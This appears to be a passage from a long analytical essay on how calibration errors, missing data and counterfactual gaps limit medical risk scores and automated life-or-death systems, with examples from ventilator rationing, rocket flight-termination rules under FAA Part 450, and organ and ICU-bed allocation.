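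Even after that recalibration, the model that used only SOFA overestimated deaths among younger patients and underestimated them among older ones. It predicted that 13% of patients under 40 would die, and 5% did. For patients over 80 it predicted 14%, and 31% died. The total number of deaths did not reveal these errors, because recalibration had already matched the predicted total to the observed one. For ten patients from each age group, the model predicts 8.7 young survivors and 8.6 old ones, while the observed rates give 9.5 and 6.9. The two errors do not cancel when a decision helps one of these groups at the other's expense.

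Hermsen and colleagues then added age to the score:

risk score = SOFA + 0.26 × (age − 18)

In the new score, ten years of age count as much as 2.6 SOFA points. A 70-year-old with a SOFA score of 4 gets 17.5, while a 30-year-old with much worse organ failure and a SOFA score of 10 gets 13.1. With age included, predicted deaths were close to observed deaths in almost every age group. However, the ranking score, where 0.5 is no better than chance, rose only from 0.54 to 0.62. (The abstract gives 0.66, which is the figure for the Chicago hospitals in the results.) The new score is therefore better at estimating how many people in a large group will survive than at choosing between two patients.

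A revised version, SOFA-2, appeared in October 2025 after tests on more than three million admissions, and it still leaves out age. *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* (Ellen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) covered its use on 64,015 admissions at a Boston hospital. SOFA-2's ranking score fell from 0.85 for patients aged 18 to 44 to 0.72 for those aged 75 and over. A model that used only SOFA-2 again predicted too many deaths among the young and too few among the old. The actual odds of death were about 1.5 times the predicted odds in the oldest group and about two-thirds of the predicted odds in the youngest.

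### Errors by race

Patients of different races can also have different death rates at the same score. Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, studied 111,885 intensive-care admissions at 118 American hospitals. They sorted the patients into the priority categories of three crisis plans. Under a plan from Pennsylvania, 2.7% of Black patients in the top category died, compared with 3.8% of white patients. The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score therefore overstated Black patients' risk of death relative to white patients', and using it in a shortage would have put some Black patients in a lower priority category than their chances of survival justified.

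The kidney grade is a likely cause. It depends on creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and Black patients have higher levels on average than white patients whose kidneys work equally well. Miller and colleagues found that Black patients were less likely to die than white patients with the same kidney grade. The problem extends beyond SOFA. *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* found that three scores predicted too many deaths in every ethnic group, with especially poor calibration for Black and Hispanic patients.

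Adding age did not remove these differences in the St Louis hospitals:

| Racial or ethnic group | Observed mortality | Predicted from SOFA | Predicted from SOFA and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 14.5% | 13.7% | 14.2% |
| Black | 12.0% | 13.6% | 13.4% |
| Hispanic | 8.9% | 13.2% | 11.9% |
| Other | 15.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |

The Hispanic figures come from only 58 patients, and for the "other" group the prediction got worse.

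Ellen and colleagues found that the calibration of SOFA-2 differed only modestly between racial groups among patients whose race was known. The largest error was for the 14.3% of patients whose race the hospital had not recorded. Of these, 14.1% died, about twice the rate in the whole sample, and their odds of death were about 1.9 times the predicted odds. One possible reason is that some patients arrived too ill for staff to complete their records. Missing data can therefore indicate a higher risk of death, and tests that exclude incomplete records may leave out the people at greatest risk.

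### New York's ventilator guideline

New York State's 2015 guideline for allocating ventilators uses SOFA twice, once when a patient first needs a ventilator and again after a trial period. If the second score is too high or has not improved, the patient can lose the ventilator to someone else. The patient would have kept it under the default, so the guideline endangers some people to help others, as the tunnel fans do.

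Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation of New York City’s Ventilator Allocation Guideline*, simulated how the guideline would have worked at one hospital system in spring 2020. They assumed that rationing would begin when patients needed more than 250 ventilators, which meant a 15-day crisis with 674 patients. They ran the simulation 10,000 times because the guideline chooses at random among patients in the same priority category. On average, 164 patients lost a ventilator or never received one. All of these patients had actually been on ventilators, and 44.4% survived, compared with 34.8% of the new patients who would have received the freed ventilators.

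In an average run, the simulation moved about 154 ventilators from one patient to another. Around 71 of the patients who lost a ventilator had survived in reality, as had 53 of those who would have received one. If nobody survives without a ventilator, as the simulation assumed, these transfers would have caused about 18 more deaths than they prevented. The evidence for such a loss is only suggestive, because chance alone would produce a gap in survival rates as large as the one between 44.4% and 34.8% about 6% of the time.

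Part of the problem was the random choice within the lowest category. Nearly half of the patients selected from it had been on a ventilator for at least a week and had a score that was either moderate or low but not improving. Of these patients, 60.6% survived. When Walsh and colleagues divided the category by current SOFA score, the share of patients who would have survived among those who lost out fell from 44.4% to 25.3%. They designed and tested this change on the same patients, so it might work less well on other patients.

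Missing data made the problem worse. About half of the daily scores lacked a component, usually the one for the brain or the liver, and the simulation treated missing components as normal. Among patients in the top category at the start, 30.7% lacked three or more of the six components. Only 20% of those patients survived, compared with 40.2% of the whole category, so some very sick patients had received scores that made them seem healthy. Missing data also became more common during the crisis. A tunnel system would make the same mistake if it recorded clean air wherever a smoke detector had burnt out.

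### Errors that vary with time and place

A score can lose its calibration as medicine improves. Poncet, Perneger and colleagues (2017), in *Determinants of the calibration of SAPS II and SAPS 3 mortality scores*, tested two versions of the Simplified Acute Physiology Score on 5,266 patients in 17 European countries. SAPS II, then about 20 years old, predicted 1,568 deaths and the newer SAPS 3 predicted 1,322, but only 1,194 patients died.

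The error in SAPS II depended heavily on the predicted risk of death. The score overestimated the risk by less than 0.04 for predictions up to 0.20, but by 0.25 for predictions around 0.75, where only about half of the patients died. Subtracting a fixed amount from every prediction would therefore not have corrected the error. The error also varied with the reason for admission, and patients with severe injuries died at 56% of the predicted rate.

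Some causes were easy to identify. SAPS II adds 17 points for AIDS, but when Poncet and colleagues recalculated the points from their own data, the figure was 9, probably because HIV treatment had improved. Other differences were harder to explain. The researchers shuffled patients among the 120 intensive-care units 1,000 times to see how much calibration would vary by chance, and the actual variation was much greater. Hospital size and national health spending were associated with some of that variation.

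In *The prognostic accuracy evaluation of SAPS 3, SOFA and APACHE II scores*, Falcão, Barros and colleagues (2019) found a different pattern of errors among 3,008 surgical patients in Brazil. Ranking scores were between 0.74 and 0.82, but calibration was poor at the lowest and highest risks. Because the pattern varies from place to place, a designer cannot apply a correction that worked in one hospital or tunnel to another.

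### Validations of machine-learning models

Machine-learning models can use many more measurements than these scores, but recent tests show similar weaknesses. *Augmenting Mortality Prediction in Critically Ill Adults With Medication Data*, published in October 2025, tested several models on 4,878 patients from a later period. All did worse than in the original test, and the machine-learning models did about as well as ordinary regression. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, still had a ranking score of 0.78 but was poorly calibrated.

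In July 2026, *Machine Learning–Augmented Traditional Analysis of Lactate vs Lactate-to-Albumin Ratio* reported better results for sepsis models trained on 3,637 patients from a multi-hospital American database and tested on 3,300 patients in Boston. The best models had a ranking score of about 0.72 for deaths in hospital within 28 days, similar to their score in the original data, and were reasonably well calibrated.

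Some tests are too small to measure calibration well. *Multicenter development of an interpretable machine learning model for prognosis*, from October 2026, used an outside group of 153 patients, ten of whom died. The ranking score was 0.81, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.71 to 0.91. With so few deaths, the true death rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 12%, so even the average prediction could be wrong by a factor of nearly two without the test showing it.

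A June 2026 review of models for sepsis, *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit*, found that fewer than half of the studies had tested their model on patients outside the data used to build it. Few had tested it on new patients as they arrived. Many studies also relied on the same two public databases, so the successful models may provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

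### Predicting the result of an action nobody took

Apart from the New York simulation's assumption about patients without ventilators, these studies compare predictions with what happened under the care patients received. Choosing between two actions also requires a counterfactual estimate, and a model can pass every test described so far and still get that estimate wrong.

Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, describe a well-known case in which researchers built a model to identify pneumonia patients whose risk of death was low enough for doctors to treat them safely at home. The model predicted a low risk for patients with asthma because, in the past, these patients had often received intensive hospital care that kept them alive. The prediction was accurate for asthma patients in hospital, but sending them home because of it would have deprived them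 of that care.

Restricting the data to people who received a treatment does not help, because the resulting model can at best estimate survival with that treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes for patients on ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. All 58 used only patients who had been on the machine, yet 11 of them aimed to help doctors decide whether to start it.

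A model's estimate of an action's effect can also be wrong if the inputs include a consequence of that action. In a British study of more than 17 million adults, smokers appeared less likely than non-smokers to die of COVID-19. The model also included lung diseases, which smoking causes, so its estimate for smoking left out some of the harm smoking does through those diseases. The result almost led France to leave smokers out of its plans to shield vulnerable people. A tunnel model could similarly understate the harm done by the fans if its inputs included the smoke density downstream after the fans had started.

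Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, use a hypothetical cancer clinic to show how an accurate model can reverse the better choice. The clinic has given radiotherapy to all of its patients with end-stage cancer. Because of the side effects, it decides to treat only those whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with slow-growing tumours live longer, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. With invented numbers for 100 patients, the case looks like this:

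| Tumour growth | Patients | Six-month survival with radiotherapy | Six-month survival without | Survivors gained by treating the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 50 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 2.5 |
| Fast | 50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 15 |

The clinic's records contain only survival with radiotherapy. A perfectly calibrated model fitted to them predicts 0.70 for slow tumours and 0.50 for fast ones, so the clinic treats the patients with slow tumours. The expected number of survivors is then 50 × 0.70 + 50 × 0.20 = 45. Treating the patients with fast tumours instead would have given 50 × 0.65 + 50 × 0.50 = 57.5.

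The model would do better on a follow-up test of ranking, even though fewer patients survive. When everyone received radiotherapy, 60 patients survived and the ranking score was 0.60. Under the new policy 45 survive, but the score rises to 0.75 because withholding treatment from the patients with the worse outlook has widened the gap between the groups. Conversely, if the clinic had treated nobody before and then began to treat the fast tumours, 15 more people would live but the score would fall from 0.73 to 0.58.

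Calibration would change in both cases. The model predicted survival of 0.50 for fast tumours, but observed survival would now be only 0.20. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in a simple setting like this one, a model that is calibrated both before and after doctors start to use it has made no difference to anyone's chances. Either treatment stayed the same, or it changed only for people on whom it had no effect. If nothing else has changed, a loss of calibration after a model comes into use therefore shows that decisions have affected outcomes, but not whether they saved lives or caused deaths.

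According to *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026), if a model is well calibrated at every probability it gives, treating the patients above a chosen threshold is guaranteed to do at least as well, on average, as treating everyone or nobody. This can fail within a subgroup. Researchers can seldom confirm that a model is this well calibrated, because a model with numerical inputs often gives each patient a different probability. The measure of benefit also counts every high-risk patient the model correctly identifies, whether or not the treatment works for that patient, so the guarantee does not protect the cancer clinic.

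More data of the same kind would not help the clinic either, because all of it would come from treated patients. *From algorithms to action* (2022) argues that, for prediction models in general, larger datasets and more flexible algorithms do not close the gap between accuracy and value for decisions, because that gap is causal. In the tunnel, records of fires with the fans on could at best confirm the estimate of 12.6 expected survivors. They would be equally compatible with 12.0 or 13.0 expected survivors with the fans off.

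*A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (February 2026) describes a way to test predictions for an action that people did not experience. When a patient has started a drug, researchers remove the drug's assumed effect from the hazard rate after that date and calculate how long the patient would have survived without it. They then check the model against these reconstructed times as if they had been observed. If the assumed effect is wrong, the reconstructed times are wrong too, and a model built on the same assumption can still pass the test.

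### Shared error in the tunnel example

Errors of this size matter a great deal when the net difference is small. In the tunnel, starting the fans raises each upstream survival probability by an estimated 0.20 and lowers each downstream one by 0.30. Suppose the estimated change for each group has an error with a standard deviation of 0.10, which all members of the group share, and the errors for the two groups are independent. The standard deviation of the net difference is then

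√((10 × 0.10)² + (6 × 0.10)²) = √1.36 = 1.17

The estimated net difference is only 0.2. If the errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1.17, the chance that the true value is positive is Φ(0.2 / 1.17), or 57%. If the errors for the 16 people were independent, the standard deviation would be √(16 × 0.10²) = 0.40 and the chance would be 69%.

These two cases diverge as the number of people grows. With 100 people upstream and 60 downstream, the estimated net difference is 2.0. If individual errors are independent, their combined standard deviation is 1.26, and the chance that the fans save lives overall rises to 94%. With shared errors, the standard deviation is 11.7 and the chance is still 57%. A system that treated shared errors as independent would become increasingly overconfident as the number of people grew.

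A single mistake can also affect both groups. If the model overstates the gain upstream and understates the loss downstream by the same amount, the two errors add up. If it overstates both the gain and the loss, perhaps because the smoke is less toxic than it assumes, they partly cancel:

| Source of error (standard deviation 0.10) | Standard deviation of the net difference | Chance that the fans save lives overall |
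|---|---|---|
| Independent for each person | 0.40 | 69% |
| Shared within each group, independent between groups | 1.17 | 57% |
| One mistake that makes the fans look better, or worse, for both groups | 1.60 | 55% |
| One mistake that overstates, or understates, both gain and loss | 0.40 | 69% |

The figure of 0.10 is an assumption, but the hospital studies suggest that it is not unreasonably large. The SOFA model was off by 0.08 for patients under 40 and 0.17 for those over 80, and SAPS II by as much as 0.25. These are errors in the estimated risk under one action, and some of the error would cancel when a system subtracts one action's estimate from the other's. If each estimate has an error of 0.10 and the two errors have a correlation of 0.5, the estimated change also has an error of 0.10. With a correlation of 0.9, that error falls to about 0.045, and the chance that the fans save lives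 overall rises to 65%.

Being 90% sure that the fans save lives overall would require estimating the change in each group's survival probability with a standard deviation of about 0.013. None of the scores described here is nearly that precise across age groups. The rule that governs pauses should specify what a system does when it is unclear whether the net difference is positive.

### Recalibration

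The simplest remedy for poor calibration is to adjust a model's predictions to match recent outcomes. In *Routine blood tests are associated with short term mortality*, Kristensen, Iversen and colleagues (2017) built a model on emergency patients at a Danish hospital and tested it in the same department three years later. The share of patients who died within 30 days had fallen from 5.3% to 4.1%, and the model now overestimated the risk. It gave 477 patients a risk of death above 25%, but only 23.9% of them died. After recalibration, it gave 169 patients a risk that high, and 39.6% of them died.

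Recalibration of this kind usually leaves the risk ranking unchanged. *Perioperative nutrition-related laboratory profiles predict outcomes after digestive procedures*, published in October 2026, used 8,456 hospital admissions to test a model that predicts death within a year. The Brier score measures the model's error as the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival). Recalibration reduced it from 0.277 to 0.227 but barely changed the ranking. About 45% of the admissions ended in death within the year, so assigning that risk to everyone would have scored about 0.25, which is better than the model's score before recalibration.

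Matching the overall death rate does not correct errors within groups, as the SOFA predictions for young and old patients show. A designer can recalibrate each group separately, but only with enough outcomes from each. Measuring a survival rate near 0.60 with a standard error of 0.013 would take about 1,400 people, even if each person's survival were independent of the others'. People in the same fire breathe the same smoke, so a tunnel operator would need data from more people than that, spread over many fires. Recalibration also relies on outcomes of the action taken, so data from fires where the fans were on can correct the estimate for fans on but not the one for fans off.

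### Randomised data

Randomised trials can show what each option does, because assigning treatment by chance makes the treated and untreated groups alike on average. Van Geloven and colleagues regard trials as the only source of data from which ordinary prediction methods can estimate outcomes under each option. They add that trials are often small and have strict entry criteria, so the results may not apply to the patients a model will later assess.

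Researchers can also randomly choose which hospitals or doctors receive the model's predictions, then compare how many patients survive with and without them. Van Geloven and colleagues and van Amsterdam and colleagues both recommend this test. It would have shown that the cancer clinic's policy was harmful, because more patients would have died where doctors used the model. Testing a tunnel system this way would mean installing it in only some tunnels, chosen at random, and waiting for enough fires to compare survival, which could take decades.

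Engineers could instead light test fires in an empty tunnel and choose the fan setting at random. Measuring the gas and heat on both sides under each setting would reduce the uncertainty about smoke. The tests could not show how quickly frightened people walk, whether they leave their cars, or what dose would kill them. Even the smoke measurements may not apply to a later fire in a lorry carrying a cargo that was not tested.

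### Model ensembles

An ensemble combines the predictions of several models, and designers often treat disagreement between the models as a measure of uncertainty. One method, stacking, trains another model to weight the predictions. In August 2026, *Deep learning-based in-hospital mortality prediction using long-term sequential data in ICU patients* reported tests of a stacked ensemble on two outside databases. The ensemble was competitive overall, but a simpler neural network ranked patients best in one database. The study also found some miscalibration, including predicted probabilities that were too close together.

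Averaging reduces only the errors that the models do not share. Suppose ten models each have an error with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the errors are independent, the average has an error of about 0.03. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because all ten models learned from the same simulated fires, the average has an error of about 0.09, but the models typically differ from that average by only about 0.045. Anyone who used this spread to judge the average's error would think the estimate twice as accurate as it is. In a new kind of fire, the models may all be wrong in the same way and agree almost perfectly.

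### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction puts a range around a forecast without assuming that errors follow a particular distribution. The designer measures the model's errors on past cases that were not used to train it, then uses those errors to set the width of the range. For a 90% range from 19 past fires, the designer would take the 18th smallest error. If that error was three survivors, the forecast of 12.6 survivors with the fans on would have a range of 9.6 to 15.6. Across many similar fires, at least 90% of such ranges would contain the true number.

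This works only if the new fire and the past ones can be treated as random draws from the same collection. That is a poor assumption for an unfamiliar emergency, and you cannot tell from the range that it has failed. The 90% is also an average over all fires, so the ranges might be right for nearly all car fires and wrong for most coach fires. With fewer than nine past fires, the only 90% range the method can give is one that includes every possible outcome.

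To choose between fan settings, the system would need a range around the net difference of 0.2. To set that range directly, the designer would have to know how wrong the model had been about the net difference in past fires. Nobody can measure that error, because nobody can observe the same fire with the fans both on and off.

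## Automated systems in use

Some automated systems already make decisions of this kind, though nobody can fully check the estimates behind them. Software that destroys a failing rocket is the most similar to the tunnel fans. It protects people on the ground but can kill the astronauts on a crewed flight. Health services also use automatic scores to help ration organs and intensive-care beds.

### Software that destroys rockets

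A large rocket that hits the ground with plenty of propellant on board usually explodes. A flight safety system prevents this by shutting down the engines or setting off charges that break open the tanks and disperse the propellant in the air. Debris still falls, but it endangers a much smaller area. Every American orbital launch up to 2019 had some form of flight safety system, according to *FAA Proposed Consequence Protection Criteria for Flight Safety Systems and Flight Abort* (Wilde, 2019). Wilde works for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches in the United States.

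In the past, a safety officer on the ground watched the rocket's track on a map and sent a destruct command if it crossed a line. Autonomous systems make that decision on board. NASA's *Considerations for Using Autonomous Flight Termination Software in Crewed Launch Vehicles* (2024) describes the only such software that the US Space Force had approved at the time. The software has a common core, a "wrapper" that connects the core to a particular rocket, and a data file for each mission.

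The data file contains the flight limits, the simplest of which is a line on a map. The software keeps calculating the instantaneous impact point, roughly where the rocket would land if its engines stopped at that moment. If the point crosses the line, the software ends the flight. Other limits apply to altitude or direction.

The FAA's *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021) uses the term "conditional limits" for lines that a rocket may cross only if it is working properly. Before the rocket reaches a populated coast, for example, the software might check its tank pressure, acceleration and rate of rotation. If any of them is outside the expected range, the software ends the flight over the sea. Engineers typically widen each range by 20% to allow for uncertainty.

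### Limits computed before launch

Before the flight, analysts simulate normal flights and malfunctions, work out where the debris would land, and place the limits accordingly. The software does not estimate anyone's chance of survival during the flight. For each break-up, the analysts draw a region that has at least a 97% chance of containing every dangerous fragment. This is much stricter than requiring the region to contain 97% of the fragments on average. If each of 100 fragments had an independent 97% chance of landing inside the region, all 100 would land there only about 5% of the time.

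The line must also allow for the delay between the impact point crossing it and the end of powered flight. Suppose the impact point moves at 2 kilometres per second, the system takes 1.5 seconds to act, and debris can land up to 8 kilometres past the impact point. The line must then be at least 2 × 1.5 + 8 = 11 kilometres from the nearest town. If a person made the decision and took another three seconds, the line would have to be 6 kilometres further back. The FAA notes that the human delay is usually the longest part of the total delay and is very uncertain.

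One reason to compute the limits in advance is that, late in a flight to orbit, the impact point may spend only a few seconds over a populated area. That leaves little time to simulate a break-up and count the people underneath. The rocket's condition may also be unclear. The FAA acknowledges that it is not always possible to tell in real time whether a failure will carry the rocket across a limit. If the analysis before launch doesn't settle whether a failure could do so, the operator should assume that it could.

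Fixed rules are also easier to inspect. An operator applying for a licence must describe each limit, the measurements it uses and the numerical criteria for ending the flight. The FAA considers such criteria far more reliable than a person's judgement that a rocket is behaving erratically. But fixed rules cannot respond to anything the analysts left out. An operator can update the risk analysis with the latest data during the countdown, but the software will not detect a crowd that gathers under the flight path after lift-off.

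A tunnel designer could use the same approach. In the example, starting the fans raises each upstream person's survival probability by 0.20 and lowers each downstream person's by 0.30, so it increases expected survivors whenever there are more than 1.5 times as many people upstream as downstream. With ten people upstream and six downstream, the ratio is 1.67, which is above that threshold. If the designer had calculated the threshold beforehand for each type of fire, the system would only need to identify the fire and count the people on each side. It could still apply the wrong threshold if it mistook a lorry fire for a car fire.

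Ending a rocket's flight can move the danger from one group to another. If a rocket fails over an island, destroying it immediately may drop debris on the people who live there, while a few more seconds of flight would take it out to sea. But those extra seconds could carry a badly damaged rocket towards a city. The FAA requires limits that lead to the lower-risk option, even if the rocket has to fly on until destroying it would reduce the risk.

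### Losing track of the rocket

Sometimes the system loses all tracking data. If only the tracking has failed, destroying the rocket would needlessly endanger people, even over the open ocean, where there may be ships and aircraft. If the failure has also sent the rocket off course, waiting could be more dangerous than destroying it.

When the data disappear, the system starts a countdown timer whose length depends on the state of the flight at that moment. The rocket keeps flying during the countdown. If the data have not returned when the timer reaches zero, the system ends the flight.

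Under FAA principles, the timer should be long enough during normal flight to cover the gaps that engineers expect, but it should run out before the rocket could cross a position limit, leave the range of useful flight paths or put people in uncontrolled areas at risk. If ordinary gaps last up to two seconds and the fastest plausible deviation would take 12 seconds to reach a limit, the timer has to last at least two seconds and run out early enough for the system to act before the 12 seconds are up.

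If the rocket had already left the range of useful flight paths when the data disappeared, the system should normally end the flight at once. If the rocket was over a populated area, the system should wait until a rocket on its normal course would have passed it. The FAA recommends further study if that wait would make debris more likely to fall on a more densely populated area.

### Conditional expected casualties

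To decide which rockets need a flight safety system, the FAA uses conditional expected casualties. This is the average number of people on the ground whom a failure would seriously injure or kill, assuming that the failure happens. In symbols,

C = 1 × P(exactly 1 casualty | failure) + 2 × P(exactly 2 | failure) + …

For example, if a failure has a 5% chance of causing exactly one casualty and a 1% chance of causing exactly two, C is 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07. Multiplying C by the probability of the failure gives the ordinary expected casualties per flight.

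Wilde illustrates the difference with airline accidents in the United States between 1984 and 2013. There were about 2.9 accidents per ten million departures, and accidents killed an average of 0.9 people on the ground. The expected number of deaths on the ground was therefore about 2.6 per ten million departures. The figure of 0.9 per accident corresponds to C, although it counts only deaths.

The main advantage of C is that it does not depend on how often rockets fail, so analysts who disagree about the failure rate can still agree on C. The failure rate is usually the largest source of uncertainty in estimates of public risk. Even the most reliable disposable rockets had failed about 1% of the time, while new models from experienced manufacturers failed in about 30% of their first launches. If C is 0.01, the expected casualties per flight are 0.0001 at a 1% failure rate and 0.003 at a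 30% rate.

A conditional estimate also suits a decision during an emergency, because the failure has already happened. In the tunnel, the estimates of 3.6 expected deaths with the fans off and 3.4 with them on are both conditional on a fire. The annual number of fires affects whether the system is worth buying, but not what it should do once a fire has started.

### The thresholds the FAA adopted

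In 2019, the FAA proposed calculating C for each second of flight before orbit, without counting the protection from a flight safety system. If C was 0.01 or more, the rocket would need a flight safety system that was 99.9% reliable, and the operator would have to show this with 95% confidence. If C was between 0.001 and 0.01, the required reliability would be 97.5%. Below 0.001, the rocket would not need a flight safety system if it met the other risk limits.

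These requirements call for very different amounts of evidence. With repeated tests alone, an operator would need about 3,000 successes in a row to show 99.9% reliability with 95% confidence, but only 119 to show 97.5%. In practice, engineers also rely on design standards and analysis.

Wilde gives several reasons for choosing 0.01. One comes from rules on storing explosives, which allow no more than one dangerous fragment per 600 square feet in places open to the public. If a person presents a target of 6 square feet, the chance of a hit is 6 / 600 = 0.01. Another is that the average fatal accident across all American aviation caused about 0.06 casualties on the ground, including 0.02 deaths. But airline accidents alone killed an average of 0.9 people on the ground, so the comparison depends heavily on which aircraft are included.

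The regulation that followed, Part 450, kept both thresholds. According to the FAA's 2021 guidance, an operator must be able to end the flight if C exceeds 0.001 in areas whose population the operator does not control, unless the FAA accepts the rocket's record as reliable enough. Above 0.01, the flight safety system must meet the highest standard. Between the two thresholds, the guidance refers to general requirements for safety-critical systems instead of the proposal's figure of 97.5%. The calculation now covers any "significant" period of flight, meaning one long enough for a safeguard to make a material difference.

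Part 450 also applies the 0.01 threshold to the decision to end a flight. The limits must keep C from exceeding 0.01 as a result of the decision itself or of the rocket straying outside the range of useful flight paths. Exceptions include failures that break up the rocket before any system could respond. The threshold is an absolute cap on harm, whereas a margin compares one group's loss with the other's gain. The tunnel fans could not meet such a cap, because starting them causes 1.8 expected deaths downstream, 180 times the threshold.

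### Columbia and Houston

The number of expected casualties depends heavily on where the debris falls. In February 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas on its way back from orbit, killing all seven astronauts. Searchers recovered about 90,000 pieces of debris, but nobody on the ground was hurt. The accident investigation board commissioned a study to find out whether this was exceptional luck. Wilde reports the results for the area where the debris actually fell, which had about 85 inhabitants per square mile:

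| Share of the shuttle's weight that reached the ground | Expected casualties | Chance of at least one casualty |
|---|---|---|
| 38% (the debris recovered) | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| 60% | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 80% | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.36 | 0.30 |

The board put the chance of at least one casualty at about 0.2. If Columbia had come down one orbit later and broken up at the same altitude, the debris would have fallen on Houston. The chance of at least one casualty would then have been between 0.89 and 0.98, depending on how much debris survived.

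If casualties occur independently, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−C), where C is the expected number of casualties. This formula reproduces the last column of the table, and for Houston it gives between 2.2 and 3.9 expected casualties. Moving the same debris to Houston multiplies the expected casualties by more than ten, while going from the lowest to the highest estimate of surviving debris multiplies them by only 2.6. For this accident, an accurate population map would have improved the estimate more than a better model of how the shuttle broke up.

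The lowest figure in the table, 0.14, is 14 times the FAA's later threshold of 0.01, so a failure can count as "high consequence" even when it will probably hurt nobody.

### Destroying a rocket with a crew on board

The FAA's estimates of public risk leave out everyone on board, so if a rocket carrying four astronauts threatens a town, they cover only the people in the town. Operators may also use the flight safety system to protect the crew, but Part 450 does not require it.

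This omission affects how engineers design the equipment. In uncrewed flight, the dangerous fault is a failure to destroy a rocket that threatens the public. A March 2023 NASA bulletin calls flight termination systems "fail-destruct", in contrast to equipment that becomes safe when it breaks. In an uncrewed rocket, many errors that the software cannot recover from may end with the vehicle being destroyed, which protects the public at the expense of the owner.

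With a crew on board, accidental destruction could kill everyone before the escape system has a chance to work. The equipment therefore has to guard against two opposite faults, and a design that prevents one can make the other more likely. Suppose a rocket has two independent destruct units, either of which can destroy it. Each has a 1% chance of failing to fire when it should and a 0.1% chance of firing when it should not:

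| Design | Chance of failing to destroy the rocket when necessary | Chance of destroying it by accident |
|---|---|---|
| One unit | 1% | 0.1% |
| Two units | 0.01% | About 0.2% |

The second unit makes a failure to fire 100 times less likely but nearly doubles the chance of accidental destruction. NASA therefore requires safeguards inside each unit. When accidental firing would directly cause the loss of the crew, the system must not fire even if any two faults occur, so in practice it needs at least three independent barriers.

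Existing rules for uncrewed rockets do not ensure this. NASA explains that the Space Force requires a switch that keeps the destruct system disarmed while people are working near the rocket, but the switch can be part of the ground equipment. Its protection can end once the ground crew has left. The Space Force also does not require in-flight monitoring of the barriers that prevent the destruct system from firing, because an accidental explosion during flight threatens neither the public nor the ground crew. One barrier could therefore fail unnoticed, and the next fault would destroy the rocket.

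According to NASA's 2024 bulletin on the software, uncrewed systems give priority to preventing a failure to destroy the vehicle, while crewed systems must generally also tolerate one fault without destroying it. Designers of crewed systems also need to consider how much of the software's reasoning the people in charge can see, and whether they can issue commands or override it.

### The escape delay

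A crewed rocket may also need a delay between the decision to end the flight and the explosion, so the capsule can get away. The delay can greatly affect the risk to both the crew and people on the ground. Suppose each of four astronauts has a 0.20 chance of survival if the rocket explodes immediately and a 0.80 chance after a three-second delay, while the delay adds 0.05 expected deaths on the ground. Waiting then reduces expected deaths by 4 × 0.60 − 0.05 = 2.35. If the rocket were falling towards a crowded stadium and the delay added three expected deaths there, waiting would increase expected deaths by 0.6.

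Neither NASA bulletin gives a length for the delay or a formula for setting it, but the delay must be long enough for the capsule to reach a safe distance from the rocket. If the capsule accelerates away from the rocket at a constant rate a, it takes a time of √(2d / a) to get a distance d away. With an acceleration of 60 metres per second squared and a safe distance of 300 metres, the minimum delay is about 3.2 seconds. For a safe distance of 600 metres, it is about 4.5 seconds.

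The maximum escape delay depends on where people are below. The FAA counts intentional escape delays as part of the total delay that the flight limits must cover. If the impact point moves at 2 kilometres per second, a 3.2-second delay means the limit must be about 6.4 kilometres further from the town. This gives the capsule time to escape and keeps the town protected, but the rocket has less room to stray before the software ends the flight. A longer delay therefore raises the risk of destroying a rocket that might have recovered.

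Moving the limit only works if there is enough space between the normal flight path and the people below. Without that space, every extra second for the crew increases the danger to people on the ground. The designer must then decide how to weigh the two groups, and Part 450 is little help because it gives the crew no weight.

### Ranking patients for livers

The UK introduced its Transplant Benefit Score for livers in 2018. When a liver becomes available from a donor who has died, the score estimates how much longer each eligible adult would live with it than without it, counting only the next five years:

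benefit = expected years alive with the liver − expected years alive without it

The score therefore estimates how much of the next five years each patient would survive with and without a transplant. Suppose an older patient would live for 1.5 years without a transplant and 4.0 with one, a benefit of 2.5 years. A younger patient would live for 3.5 years without a transplant and 4.6 with one, a benefit of 1.1 years, so the older patient comes first. But if a transplant would add eight years to the older patient's life in total and 20 to the younger patient's, ranking them by lifetime benefit would reverse the order.

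Transplant specialists have reported that the score can put younger patients at a disadvantage and that some of its predictions for patients with liver cancer are implausible. The five-year limit can disadvantage younger patients even when every prediction is correct. The liver cancer problem is a fault in the predictions themselves, and it may be hard to detect from waiting-list records because nobody can observe how long a patient who received a transplant would have lived without one. If doctors transplant the sickest patients first, those who remain on the list are healthier than average, and a model fitted to their records can overestimate survival without a transplant unless it corrects for this.

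### Intensive-care beds in Minas Gerais

The Brazilian state of Minas Gerais introduced a new platform for allocating hospital beds in 2026, and several disputes soon followed. The state's news agency, Agência Minas, reported more than 1.3 million requests for hospital admission in 2023, including 79,143 for intensive care. The new platform replaced SUSfácil, which had been in use since 2006. The state announced the change in October 2025 in Agência Minas' *Minas aprimora regulação para agilizar transferências e busca de leitos no SUS*, which promised artificial intelligence and real-time data. A health-technology laboratory at the Federal University of Rio Grande do Norte developed the new platform.

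The platform, Core-MG, requires hospitals to enter certain clinical details. It then generates priority indicators and makes a first classification of each case, according to Agência Minas. Doctors who oversee transfers assess the requests. These descriptions concern the urgency or severity of a case, which, as in the cancer clinic, differs from how much a patient would gain from treatment.

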